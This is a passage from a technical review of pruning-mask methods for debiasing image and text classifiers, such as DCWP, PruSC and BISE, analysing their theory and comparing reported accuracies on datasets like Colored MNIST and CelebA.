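By symmetry, the error is the probability that the score of a sample from class 1 comes out negative. Its average score, in units of the invariant weight, is π_inv + (2p−1)Σα_iπ_i. Park and colleagues then apply Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent, bounded quantities can stray far from its average. The result is

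$$\text{training error}\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\big(\pi_{\text{inv}}+(2p-1)\sum_i\alpha_i\pi_i\big)^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right),\qquad \text{test error}\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2\,\pi_{\text{inv}}^2}{1+4\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\right)$$

The second bound is the first with p = ½. Raising any π_i lowers the training bound but does not change the test bound. Park and colleagues interpret this as an unavoidable gap. When correlations are strong, they argue, the search favors keeping the spurious weights because doing so improves performance on the training data.

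It helps to put numbers in. Take D = 15 and p = 0.99, and set every ratio α_i to 1, roughly the value in their simulation at that p. We can then compare the bounds with the exact errors, counting a tied score as half an error:

| Weights kept | Training bound | Actual training error | Test bound | Actual test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen | 0.0006 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.94 | 0.40 |
| Only the invariant one | 1.94 | 0 | 1.94 | 0 |

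An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 1.94 gives no information. If the invariant weight is always kept, the test bound drops below 1 only when the squared ratios sum to less than about 0.47. If there are fifteen equal ratios, each must be below 0.18. With no spurious weights, the bound is still 0.27.

In the second row, deleting every spurious weight makes the classifier perfect, but the theorem's test bound does not change, and its training bound rises from 0.0006 to 1.94 even though the training error is essentially 0 with or without those weights. The bounds do not reflect the improvement because the proof allows each spurious term its full range of values even when the mask always removes it.

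A gap between two upper bounds does not prove a gap between the errors, since each error can lie anywhere below its bound. The errors in the first row do differ, by 40 percentage points, but that figure comes from counting outcomes, not from the theorem. It also describes the unpruned network, and does not show whether a mask search would leave that network unpruned.

The worry survives if we look at the loss that MRM minimises. The theorem counts misclassifications, and by that count the invariant weight alone is already perfect on biased data, so even a tiny sparsity penalty would favour the right mask. Cross-entropy also falls when correct scores get larger. With all weights equal to 1, it behaves like this:

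| Spurious weights kept beside the invariant one | Loss at p = 0.99 | Loss at p = 0.5 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.313 | 0.313 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.410 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.576 | 31% |
| 15 | 0.0000003 | 1.256 | 40% |

On the biased data, adding the first spurious weight lowers the loss by 0.18, so the weight stays in the subnetwork if the penalty per weight is less than 0.18.

A stronger penalty brings a different risk, that of deleting the invariant weight. Suppose the penalty leaves room for four weights. The invariant weight with three spurious ones has a loss of 0.0216, and four spurious weights have a loss of 0.0228. With a difference that small, a noisy search could easily choose the four spurious weights. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* makes this criticism of Zhang and colleagues, arguing that pruning a finished network can discard invariant features when undetected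 spurious features guide it. The paper proposes imposing sparsity throughout training instead, which can't be done for a network that is already trained.

The severity of this problem depends on the scale of the weights, which the theorem leaves out. If the weights were all 5 instead of 1, the invariant weight alone would have a loss of only 0.007, and a mild penalty could remove all the others. The toy example therefore shows that biased data give the search little help, but not that the search must fail.

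### What bias-conflicting samples add

Theorem 2 changes the training data and keeps everything else. With probability φ, each spurious input now takes the value opposite to the class, and otherwise it behaves as before. It then agrees with the class with probability (1−φ)p, and the factor 2p − 1 in the training bound becomes 2p(1−φ) − 1. The factor reaches 0 at

$$\varphi = 1-\frac{1}{2p}$$

which is 0.495 for p = 0.99. At that point each spurious input is right half the time, and keeping its weight no longer lowers the training bound.

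The training and test bounds are now equal, which Park and colleagues say guarantees better generalisation. In the worked example, however, they become equal because the training bound rises from 0.0006 to 1.94, without any error going down.

In the p = 0.5 column of the last table, where the data are balanced, each additional spurious weight increases the loss, from 0.313 with none to 1.256 with fifteen. On balanced data a spurious input only adds noise to the score, which raises the average cross-entropy. Training a mask on such data therefore favors deleting all the spurious weights, even without a sparsity penalty. This also explains why the oracle search of Zhang and colleagues could succeed where a search on the original training data might not. Real datasets contain few bias-conflicting samples, so the practical substitute for balanced data is to upweight those few while training the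 mask.

### How MRM fared in later tests

Park and colleagues ran MRM as a baseline on their own datasets. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.995, it reached 60.98% unbiased accuracy, compared with 62.36% for standard training. The other settings look much the same:

| ρ | Colored MNIST, standard | Colored MNIST, MRM | Corrupted CIFAR-10, standard | Corrupted CIFAR-10, MRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 62.36% | 60.98% | 22.02% | 23.92% |
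| 0.99 | 81.73% | 80.42% | 28.00% | 27.77% |
| 0.98 | 89.33% | 89.31% | 34.63% | 33.53% |
| 0.95 | 95.22% | 95.23% | 45.66% | 47.00% |

On the bias-conflicting faces of Biased FFHQ, MRM scored 54.75% and standard training 52.25%. Across all nine comparisons, MRM scored higher in four and lower in five, never by more than 2.5 points. The scores are averages over four runs, reported without any measure of spread, so the individual differences are weak evidence that either method is better. They do rule out a gain close to the 15 points that Zhang and colleagues found on their coloured digits.

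The disagreement may come from the training data. Zhang and colleagues' data had roughly ten times the share of bias-conflicting images, and Park and colleagues consider such images decisive. Starting accuracy doesn't explain the disagreement, since the uncorrected networks were about equally bad when Park and colleagues' data had ρ = 0.995. The implementations may also differ. Park and colleagues restate MRM's objective with the absolute-value penalty. *REST* (2023), which also uses MRM as a baseline, describes it as alternating between mask search and retraining until the network is sparse enough, whereas the original runs each step once. Zhang and colleagues stress that the sparsity level has to be right.

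The hardest test so far is in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), which applies a separate implementation of MRM to images with a spurious feature in the top part and the intended feature in the bottom part. The spurious feature predicted the class perfectly in training (ρ = 1), and the network learned to ignore the bottom part. On test images that broke this correlation, the subnetworks did no better than chance. The paper's explanation is that such a network contains no unbiased subnetwork.

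That may be true, but the experiment can't establish it. At ρ = 1 the training data contain no bias-conflicting samples, so nothing in them distinguishes a mask that keeps the intended feature from one that keeps the spurious one. A search on those data would fail even if a good subnetwork existed. One might well exist, since masks can pick digit classifiers out of random weights. To find out, one could freeze the same network and train a mask on images where the two parts are unrelated, as Zhang and colleagues did with their digits.

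## Mask objectives aimed at the spurious attribute

MRM trains its mask on the biased data alone, without information about which samples break the correlation. Four later methods get this information from the mistakes of a biased network, clusters in the embeddings, attribute labels, or separate unbiased data. The first three usually fine-tune the remaining weights after applying the mask, and their accuracies below include this fine-tuning.

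### Finding bias-conflicting samples through mistakes

The method in the pruning paper by Park and colleagues is called Debiased Contrastive Weight Pruning, or DCWP. It begins with a second network that they deliberately make biased, by training it with a generalised cross-entropy loss:

$$\ell_{\text{GCE}}=\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and q is 0.7. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^q. An image with p = 0.9 therefore keeps 93% of its usual influence on the weights, but one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%. Red 3s soon become easy and go on to dominate the training, while the green 3s lose influence. After 2,000 training steps on Colored MNIST, Park and colleagues treat every training image that this network misclassifies as bias-conflicting. (For Corrupted CIFAR-10 they use another procedure,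 which combines predictions from several passes over the data.)

The selection is imperfect, especially on Biased FFHQ. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.99, 86% of the selected images were bias-conflicting, and the selection included 75% of all such images. On Biased FFHQ, both figures were about 31%. The method selected roughly 98 faces, and 30 of them were among the 96 bias-conflicting faces in the training set. This is still much better than random selection, since only 0.5% of the training faces are bias-conflicting.

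Park and colleagues then train the main network in the standard way, freeze it and train one logit per weight. Write S for the whole training set, S_c for the images selected as bias-conflicting and S_a for the rest. The mask minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}}\,\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}\ell_i+\frac{1}{|S_a|}\sum_{i\in S_a}\ell_i+\lambda_{\text{align}}\big[K(S_c,S)+K(S_a,S_c)\big]+\lambda_1\sum_k|l_k|$$

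where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy of the masked network on image i and l_k is the logit of weight k. The contrastive loss K compares each image in a set V, called the anchor, with images of the same class in a set V⁺, called positives:

$$K(V,V^+)=-\sum_{i\in V}\frac{1}{|V^+_{y_i}|}\sum_{j\in V^+_{y_i}}\log\frac{\exp(z_i^\top z_j/t)}{\sum_{a\in V,\,a\neq i}\exp(z_i^\top z_a/t)}$$

The embeddings z have length 1, V⁺_{y_i} contains the images in V⁺ that share the anchor's class, and t is a temperature. Minimising K raises the anchor's similarity to the images in the numerator and lowers its similarity to those in the denominator.

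After 2,000 steps, the method deletes every weight whose logit is below 0 and fine-tunes the others with the same cross-entropy and contrastive terms. Park and colleagues also tried resetting the surviving weights to their initial values, as MRM does. This helped less than fine-tuning from the trained values, even with three times as many steps.

The weight λ_up is 80 during mask training, but the paper is unclear about its effect. The formula averages over each set before multiplying, which would give the bias-conflicting images 80/81 of the total weight, or 99%. However, Park and colleagues write that they implement the weighting by oversampling. If they draw each selected image 80 times as often as any other, the 249 bias-conflicting images at ρ = 0.995 would make up 27% of the draws, assuming that the selection finds them all. Neither share matches the balanced data that their second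 theorem recommends, because with ten digits and ten colours, bias-conflicting images must make up 90% for colour to be independent of the digit.

DCWP nevertheless did well in the paper's experiments. On Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.995, its unbiased accuracy was 93.41%, compared with 62.36% for standard training and 86.74% for the best competing method, by Lee and colleagues. At ρ = 0.95, where standard training already reached 95.22%, DCWP reached 98.02%. Compared with standard training, it raised accuracy on the bias-conflicting faces of Biased FFHQ from 52.25% to 60.35%, and worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 47.02% to 79.30%. DCWP's score on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.95 is given as 56.17% in the main results but 60.24% in the appendix.

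To test how much the selection matters, Park and colleagues replaced the biased network with an ordinary one that they stopped early. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 at ρ = 0.99, it found slightly more of the bias-conflicting images (80%), but only 20% of the images it selected were bias-conflicting. Unbiased accuracy fell from 41.56% to 36.21%, still above the 28.00% of standard training. Wrongly selected images therefore seem to reduce accuracy.

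### Clusters in place of the attribute

A network that fits its training data almost perfectly makes few mistakes from which to infer the spurious attribute. Le and colleagues therefore look for the attribute in the embeddings, using a method called PruSC (Pruning Spurious Correlations). PruSC assumes misalignment, meaning that the encoder places images with the same spurious attribute close together. If it does, k-means clusters can replace the missing attribute labels.

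The method divides the training embeddings into eight clusters. A cluster is dominated by a class if at least 90% of its images belong to that class, and neutral otherwise. An image counts as a hard case if another class dominates its cluster. In CelebA, a blond man in a cluster of mostly non-blond men would be a hard case.

The hard cases go into a smaller dataset for training the mask. This dataset has p images per class and is about a tenth the size of the full training data. The remaining images of class i come in equal numbers from each cluster that class i dominates and each neutral cluster. Suppose p is 3,700, there are 700 blond hard cases, blond faces dominate two clusters, and no clusters are neutral. Each of the two clusters then contributes 1,500 blond faces, whatever its size. This balances the spurious attribute only to the extent that the clusters correspond to it.

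For an anchor x with embedding z, the positives are images of the same class from other clusters, and the negatives are images from the same cluster, whatever their class. The contrastive loss is

$$\ell_{\text{con}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{P}\log\frac{\exp(z^\top z_i^+/t)}{\sum_{p=1}^{P}\exp(z^\top z_p^+/t)+\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(z^\top z_n^-/t)}$$

where P and N are the numbers of positives and negatives. The complete mask objective adds ordinary cross-entropy and the plain sparsity penalty:

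$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\alpha\sum_k l_k+\beta\sum_x\ell_{\text{con}}(x)$$

Le and colleagues then fine-tune the remaining weights for two to five passes over the small dataset, using cross-entropy alone. Keeping the contrastive loss at this stage lowered worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 89.6% to 67.7%. They suspect the mask has already arranged the embeddings, and rearranging them with so little data distorts the weights.

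### One contrastive step on four images

The two contrastive losses act on different pairs. Suppose 3s are usually red and 8s are usually green, and the anchor is a red 3, compared with another red 3, a green 3 and a red 8. The encoder groups images mainly by colour, so the anchor's similarity is 0.9 to the other red 3, 0.8 to the red 8 and 0.1 to the green 3. The temperature is 0.5.

In DCWP, the anchor is bias-aligned, so its positive is the green 3, and the denominator contains only the other bias-aligned image, the second red 3. Its contribution to the loss is −0.1/0.5 + 0.9/0.5 = 1.6. In PruSC, assume that the clusters follow colour. The green 3 is again the positive, but both the second red 3 and the red 8 are negatives, and the loss is

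$$-\log\frac{e^{0.2}}{e^{0.2}+e^{1.8}+e^{1.6}}=2.30$$

Now take one gradient step of size 0.1, treating the three similarities as numbers that can change freely. (A real step changes the mask's logits, and the similarities move only as far as the frozen weights allow.)

| Similarity of the anchor to | Before | After a DCWP step | After a PruSC step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green 3 (same digit) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
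| Other red 3 (same digit and colour) | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Red 8 (same colour) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

Both losses pull the red 3 towards the green 3, which raises the same-digit similarity S_y. Both also push the two red 3s apart, which breaks up the tight group of red 3s, although separating examples of the same digit looks odd for a classifier. Only PruSC pushes the red 3 away from the red 8, which would lower the same-colour similarity S_b.

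DCWP partly makes up for this when the green 3 is the anchor, because it then pushes the green 3 away from the red 8. But with two classes and two colours, whenever two images have the same colour and different digits, one is bias-aligned and the other is bias-conflicting. Such a pair never appears in a denominator of the formula, so only the cross-entropy terms can separate the two images. With ten colours, the loss pushes apart a red 8 and a red 5, which are both bias-conflicting. Park and colleagues chose this design because *Correct-N-Contrast* pushes apart only images with different classes and the same attribute, which are often scarce in biased data. DCWP can use the abundant bias-aligned images instead.

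PruSC's advantage may be small in practice. On CelebA the clusters are about 97% pure by hair colour, so most of an anchor's negatives belong to its own class, like the second red 3 in the example. When Le and colleagues restricted the negatives to images of a different class, worst-group accuracy fell, which they suggest was because too few negatives remained. A standard contrastive loss, which uses class labels but not the clusters, gave higher average accuracy than PruSC (92.2% against 91.0%) but lower worst-group accuracy.

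### What PruSC achieved, and the rerun of DCWP

Le and colleagues compared both methods on ResNet-50 networks with standard training, using masks that removed about half of the weights. Each cell gives average and then worst-group accuracy:

| | CelebA | ISIC | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 90.1% / 49.7% | 86.9% / 34.4% | 91.5% / 74.9% |
| DCWP, rerun | 88.9% / 73.2% | 86.4% / 45.1% | 82.2% / 66.4% |
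| PruSC | 91.0% / 89.7% | 86.1% / 75.1% | 89.4% / 82.5% |
| GroupDRO, with attribute labels | 93.0% / 88.7% | 87.7% / 59.0% | 90.3% / 87.0% |

On ISIC, PruSC outperformed GroupDRO even though PruSC's training data contained no malignant lesions with coloured patches and GroupDRO received artificial examples of that group. On Waterbirds, PruSC improved on standard training by less than eight points and scored below GroupDRO.

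DCWP did worse than standard training on Waterbirds, by 8.5 points in the worst group and 9.3 points on average. Le and colleagues give only a general explanation, not one specific to this dataset. They say a network with about 99% training accuracy makes too few mistakes, so they took the mistakes from earlier in its training. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, so 1% is only 48, while 240 birds appear on the unusual background.

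That choice may have put DCWP at a disadvantage. The original method trains a separate network to be biased, so it does not depend on the main network's mistakes. The rerun seems closer to the variant with an early-stopped network, which also did worse in Park and colleagues' own test. Too few mistakes would explain a lack of improvement, but a loss of nine points in average accuracy suggests that something else went wrong. The heavy weight on bias-conflicting images may have fallen largely on images that were merely difficult. Park and colleagues also pruned a different amount, removing about 90% of the weights on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The rerun shows that DCWP can fail outside the datasets its developers chose, but not why it failed.

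Le and colleagues compared groupings more directly by keeping PruSC's contrastive loss and changing only how they grouped the CelebA faces, building the balanced dataset to match. Worst-group accuracy on a ResNet-18 was 64.9% with groups based on early mistakes, 84.8% with true gender labels, and about 90% with the eight clusters. Surprisingly, the clusters beat the true labels. Le and colleagues suggest this is because groups defined by distance suit a loss that also works on distances. But gender labels give only two groups, and PruSC was unreliable with fewer than eight clusters, so the number of groups may explain part of the difference.

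Clusters can also capture several attributes at once. Le and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy for each of six CelebA attributes. It rose from 42.3% to 89.6% for the absence of a beard and from about 79% to 88.7% for both heavy makeup and lipstick. For "young" it fell from 88.2% to 82.0% in their table, although they write that it rose for every attribute.

PruSC uses no attribute labels for training or tuning. However, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA depends on the share of weights removed, and is highest at 40% to 50%. Average accuracy barely changes until about 70% of the weights are removed, so someone without attribute labels would have little to guide them in choosing how many to remove.

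### Limiting what a second head can predict

Bias-Invariant Subnetwork Extraction (BISE), the method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, uses the attribute labels directly. It trains the mask to keep the class predictable while making it harder for a second head to predict b from the embedding. With b̂ for the attribute that the second head predicts, the mask minimises

$$J=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_j\,\ell(\hat y_j,y_j)+\gamma\,I(\hat b;b),\qquad r_j=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{C\rho}&\text{if sample } j \text{ is bias-aligned}\\[2mm]\dfrac{C-1}{C(1-\rho)}&\text{if it is bias-conflicting}\end{cases}$$

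The weights r_j exactly reproduce the proportions of an unbiased dataset. With ten classes, bias-aligned samples get a tenth of the total weight and bias-conflicting samples get the rest. At ρ = 0.995, one bias-conflicting image counts as much as 1,791 bias-aligned ones, compared with 80 if DCWP is read as oversampling. For CelebA, where most faces are dark-haired, De Moura Matos and colleagues give each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender a quarter of the total weight.

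The training alternates between the mask and the second head:

1. Freeze the network and train the second head for 50 passes over the biased training data.
2. For ten passes, update the mask to lower J and the second head to predict b better.
3. Halve the temperature of the switches and train the second head alone for another 50 passes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the temperature falls below 0.001.

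The second head has to keep learning, because the mask could otherwise fool an outdated head without removing any information about the attribute.

In the biased training data, even a perfect digit classifier carries a lot of information about colour, so De Moura Matos and colleagues propose computing the information term only on bias-conflicting samples. This works well with ten classes, because the digit then rules out only one of the ten colours, which provides 0.15 of a possible 3.32 bits of information. With two classes it is counterproductive, because hair colour completely determines gender among non-blond women and blond men. An encoder that represents only hair colour would therefore receive close to the maximum penalty. The paper describes no separate rule for two-class data, but the reweighted cross-entropy works against this penalty, and BISE did improve accuracy on CelebA.

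When attribute labels are missing, they train another network for a single pass over the data and use its predicted class in place of b. Like DCWP, this relies on the spurious attribute being easy to learn. It also requires that each class usually occur with a different attribute value.

Fine-tuning is optional in BISE. It consists of 50 passes over the biased training data with the same sample weights. The complete procedure gave these results:

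| Dataset and measure | Standard training | BISE with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.99, unbiased | 88.9% | 98.1% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.997, unbiased | 66.1% | 95.9% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.999, unbiased | 10.0% | 60.5% |
| CelebA, unbiased | 76.5% | 91.8% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.6% | 81.0% |

At ρ = 0.999, the network with standard training does no better than guessing, and the corrected accuracy varies widely between runs (standard deviation 9.4 points). On BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.997, a method that retrains the whole network with a contrastive loss reaches 97.3%, slightly more than BISE. For all three datasets in the table, De Moura Matos and colleagues chose the mask by its accuracy on validation data that they describe as unbiased. These data are a further source of information about the attribute.

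Corrupted CIFAR-10 allows an unusually fair comparison with DCWP, because both teams started from pretrained ResNet-18 networks, and their uncorrected accuracies are within two points of each other. The table gives unbiased accuracy, with the gain over the uncorrected network in brackets:

| ρ | DCWP | BISE with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.995 | 35.90% (+13.9) | 34.18% (+12.2) |
| 0.99 | 41.56% (+13.6) | 42.44% (+15.6) |
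| 0.98 | 49.01% (+14.4) | 50.53% (+17.1) |
| 0.95 | 56.17% (+10.5) | 57.22% (+10.0) |

BISE used the true attribute of every training image, while DCWP used only its imperfect selection. Their accuracies still differ by less than two points in every comparison, so attribute labels seem to have helped little here, though other differences between the methods could hide a larger effect.

### A mask trained on unbiased data

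*Debiasing surgeon* (Nahon et al., 2024) introduces FFW, which trains its mask on unbiased data, as in MRM's first experiment with coloured digits. According to De Moura Matos and colleagues, FFW keeps all the trained weights and is meant to show that unbiased subnetworks exist. It is therefore a reference point for other methods and not a practical correction.

FFW needs unbiased data. When De Moura Matos and colleagues ran it on biased data from BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99, accuracy fell from 88.9% to 80.6%.

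FFW also seems to fail with unbiased data on Multi-Color MNIST, where it scores 36.37%, compared with 58.2% for standard training. But these scores are plain averages over four groups, defined by whether the left and right colours match the digit:

| Colours that match the digit | Standard training | BISE with fine-tuning | FFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 100.0% | 100.0% | 34.57% |
| Left only | 97.2% | 97.5% | 35.17% |
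| Right only | 30.3% | 71.1% | 39.86% |
| Neither | 5.2% | 13.7% | 35.85% |
| Plain average | 58.2% | 70.6% | 36.37% |
| Average if colours were independent of the digit | 16.7% | 27.3% | 36.1% |

The last row weights each group by how often it would occur if both colours were independent of the digit. Each colour would then match the digit in one image in ten, so neither would match in 81% of images. FFW is the best of the three by this measure. With its mask, accuracy is almost the same in all four groups, but low. The improvement from BISE comes mostly from images in which only the left colour is misleading. When both colours are misleading, the BISE-corrected network still gets fewer than one digit in seven right.

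FFW shows what one search found with better data. Another search could find a more accurate subnetwork in the same weights, so FFW is not a strict upper limit on what a mask can achieve.

### Different assumptions

All four methods require class labels for the samples that train the mask. Their other requirements differ:

| Method | What must hold | Data used to train the mask | Weights trained afterwards |
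|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP | A biased network misclassifies mainly bias-conflicting samples | Full biased training set | Yes, with nearly the same loss |
| PruSC | The embeddings cluster by attribute | A class-balanced tenth of the training set | Yes, with cross-entropy |
| BISE | Someone has labelled b, or a briefly trained network predicts it | Full biased training set, reweighted | Optional |
| FFW | Unbiased data are available | Unbiased training set | No |

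DCWP and PruSC depend on opposite properties of the trained network. PruSC works best on a badly misaligned encoder, whose clusters reveal the attribute. If a network relied on colour only in its head, its embeddings could cluster by digit, which would give PruSC little information about colour. DCWP could still find the green 3s if its biased network misclassified them.

Selecting the final model may introduce more information about the attribute. For Biased FFHQ, Park and colleagues chose the model with the highest unbiased accuracy, which requires data balanced by attribute. DCWP's result on that dataset therefore depends partly on attribute labels, although its training loss never uses them.

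### How much the mask contributes

Because these methods also retrain weights on reweighted or balanced data, a high final accuracy says little about the mask. Both Park and colleagues and Le and colleagues ran a useful control, in which they skipped the mask and fine-tuned the whole network:

| Experiment | Standard training | Fine-tuning without a mask | Mask and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
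| DCWP, Colored MNIST at ρ = 0.99, unbiased accuracy | 43.10% | 79.28% | 87.96% |
| DCWP, CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 47.02% | 67.85% | 79.30% |
| PruSC, CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 50.2% | 78.9% | 89.6% |

The mask adds 8.7 to 11.5 points across the three rows. Fine-tuning without the mask achieves about 81% of the total improvement in the first row, 65% in the second and 73% in the third. The Colored MNIST figures come from experiments with plain stochastic gradient descent.

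Adding a mask can greatly reduce worst-group accuracy. In the same CelebA experiments, Le and colleagues trained a mask with cross-entropy and the sparsity penalty but without the contrastive loss, then fine-tuned it on the balanced data. Worst-group accuracy was 41.8%, 37 points lower than with no mask. Le and colleagues take this as evidence that the contrastive loss finds the right subnetwork. That may well be true, but it does not explain why the other mask was so harmful, since the fine-tuning data were the same.

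Fine-tuning with an ordinary loss can also leave a masked network biased. Park and colleagues trained a mask with a loss that upweighted the bias-conflicting digits, then fine-tuned the surviving weights with ordinary cross-entropy. Unbiased accuracy was only 50.29%, against 84.79% when they kept the upweighting during fine-tuning. Either the mask had corrected little by itself, or ordinary training on biased data restored the reliance on colour.

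De Moura Matos and colleagues do not report fine-tuning the unmasked network with their sample weights, so the BISE results after fine-tuning cannot be divided in the same way. The best evidence for BISE's mask is therefore the accuracy before any network weights change.

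## What a mask achieves when no weight is changed

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested their masked networks before changing any weight, which isolates the effect of the mask. For three of their five datasets, they report results for both the final mask and the mask that scored best on unbiased validation data during mask training.

| Dataset and measure | Standard training | Last mask | Mask chosen on validation data |
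|---|---|---|---|
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.99, unbiased | 88.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.995, unbiased | 75.1% | 91.2% | 92.2% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.997, unbiased | 66.1% | 88.3% | 90.8% |
| BiasedMNIST, ρ = 0.999, unbiased | 10.0% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| CelebA, unbiased | 76.5% | 90.1% | 89.7% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 59.6% | 67.9% | 80.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.95, unbiased | 47.2% | 55.4% | – |
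| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.98, unbiased | 33.4% | 42.8% | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.99, unbiased | 26.9% | 23.1% | – |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ρ = 0.995, unbiased | 22.0% | 21.9% | – |
| Multi-Color MNIST, plain average | 58.2% | 60.3% | – |

On CelebA, CivilComments and BiasedMNIST with ρ up to 0.997, the chosen mask alone provides 78% to 97% of the improvement that the complete procedure achieves with fine-tuning. On BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.999, it provides only 11%. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the mask gains 8 to 9 points at the two lower values of ρ and nothing at the two higher ones.

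The two-point gain on Multi-Color MNIST partly reflects a trade between groups of digits. Accuracy rises from 30.3% to 44.5% on digits where only the right colour matches, but falls from 97.2% to 88.8% on those where only the left colour matches. When neither colour matches, the masked network still gets only 7.7% right.

The method also works when a briefly trained network's predictions replace the attribute labels. Masks chosen this way scored within half a point of the figures in the table on BiasedMNIST up to ρ = 0.997. On CelebA they averaged 87.5%, though only over the three best runs.

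### Pruning controls

Every mask also makes the network smaller, so the improvement could come from size alone. De Moura Matos and colleagues tested this on BiasedMNIST at ρ = 0.99 by removing filters in three different orders, without fine-tuning. Removing filters at random lowered accuracy quickly. Magnitude pruning, a standard method that removes the filters with the smallest weights first, lowered it more slowly but never raised it above the original network's. Removing filters in the order of their trained logits raised accuracy above the original network's over a limited range. Accuracy peaked near the method's own threshold for keeping a filter, then fell to the 10% expected from random guessing as more filters were removed.

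Pruning a network only to reduce its size can make it less reliable. De Moura Matos and colleagues cite several studies in which compressed networks matched the originals on average but did worse on rare or difficult groups, and others in which they were less robust to changes in the data. A small group contributes little to average accuracy, so a method that preserves only the average can reduce accuracy on that group without anyone noticing.

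Neither control uses any information about colour, however, whereas the trained mask sees the colour label of every training image. An ablation on the same dataset shows which part of the mask's training loss makes use of that information:

| Cross-entropy reweighted | Penalty on colour information | Unbiased accuracy | Share of network removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.9% | 5.8% |
| No | Yes | 91.1% | 18.7% |
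| Yes | No | 96.0% | 18.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 96.1% | 20.9% |

Reweighting accounts for most of the gain over the original 88.9%. The penalty, which limits how well a second head can predict colour, makes no measurable difference to accuracy once reweighting is used, although it removes slightly more of the network.

Colour can still be read from the embeddings after masking. De Moura Matos and colleagues trained a new linear classifier to predict colour from the frozen embeddings of unbiased images. Its accuracy was 97.6% on the original encoder and 82.1% (standard deviation 7.3 points) on the masked one, compared with 10% for guessing. The masked network classifies 96% of unbiased digits correctly, so its head must make little use of the remaining colour information. The study did not compare S_b with S_y, so the digit plot by Park and colleagues is still the main evidence that a mask alone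 can change the geometry.

### Choosing the mask with unbiased data

In the first row of the ablation, a mask trained with ordinary cross-entropy on biased data gained three points. This is a little surprising, because that loss rewards keeping the filters that respond to colour. The gain is probably due partly to the unbiased validation set, since selecting a mask with it can find a good one that training happened to pass through.

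Using balanced validation data to choose a mask, instead of taking the last one from training, helps most on CivilComments, where it accounts for 12.5 of the 20.8 points by which the mask improves worst-group accuracy. The chosen mask switches off 26% of the neurons that have a switch and the last one switches off 46%, so mask training evidently continued past its best point. On BiasedMNIST the choice adds 0.4 points at ρ = 0.99 and 2.5 at ρ = 0.997, and on CelebA it adds nothing. Balanced validation data can also be used in other ways, for example to fit a new head, so a fair comparison has to give every correction the same data.

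For Corrupted CIFAR-10 and Multi-Color MNIST, De Moura Matos and colleagues report results only for the last mask, which may partly explain why they are poor. At ρ = 0.99, the three Corrupted CIFAR-10 runs average 23.1% with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. With that much spread, at least one run must have reached almost 30%, above the original network's 26.9%, and at least one must have ended below 17%. Mask training was therefore unreliable, and even a small balanced set might have been enough to reject the worst run.

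### Opposite results on CelebA

In an ablation on CelebA, Le and colleagues tested the PruSC mask without fine-tuning. Worst-group accuracy was 43.7%, compared with 89.6% after fine-tuning. The uncorrected ResNet-18 scored 48.5% or 50.2%, depending on the table, so the mask alone seems to have slightly lowered worst-group accuracy. Unbiased accuracy also fell, from 82.0% to 74.4%.

De Moura Matos and colleagues raised unbiased accuracy on the same task from 76.5% to about 90% with a mask alone. Both teams took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it to recognise blond hair. Such a network can therefore contain a good subnetwork for the task, so the dataset doesn't explain PruSC's result. Validation data can't explain it either, because De Moura Matos and colleagues' last mask did just as well as the one chosen with that data.

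The methods differ in several other ways. PruSC puts a switch on every weight, draws random masks during training and relies on clusters. BISE, the method of De Moura Matos and colleagues, has 3,840 switches for whole filters, makes no random draws and uses the true gender labels.

The averages that Le and colleagues report also imply that the masked network has low accuracy on both blond women and blond men. In the CelebA test set, 85% of the faces are non-blond, 14% are blond women and 1% are blond men. The masked network averages 89.6%, so the group at 43.7% can't be either of the large non-blond groups, because that would have pulled the average below 77%. If the group is blond men, the average and the unbiased accuracy together imply about 66% for blond women. If it is blond women, they imply about 59% for blond men. Before masking, accuracy was 98.9% for blond women and 50.2% for blond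 men.

Either way, the masked network calls far too many blond people non-blond, women included. Meanwhile, the gap between blond women and blond men shrinks from 49 points to about 22 in the first case and 15 in the second. The mask may thus have reduced the dependence on gender while shifting all the scores towards "non-blond", an error that a small change to the head could correct. Worst-group accuracy alone would hide such partial success. (These estimates are rough, because they treat unbiased accuracy as the plain average of the four groups. That fits the figures that Le and colleagues give for standard training and for the complete PruSC method to within half a point, but their figure for GroupDRO is two points below such an average. An equal discrepancy here would make both gaps about ten points wider, still well below 49.)

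### What pruning adds to reweighting

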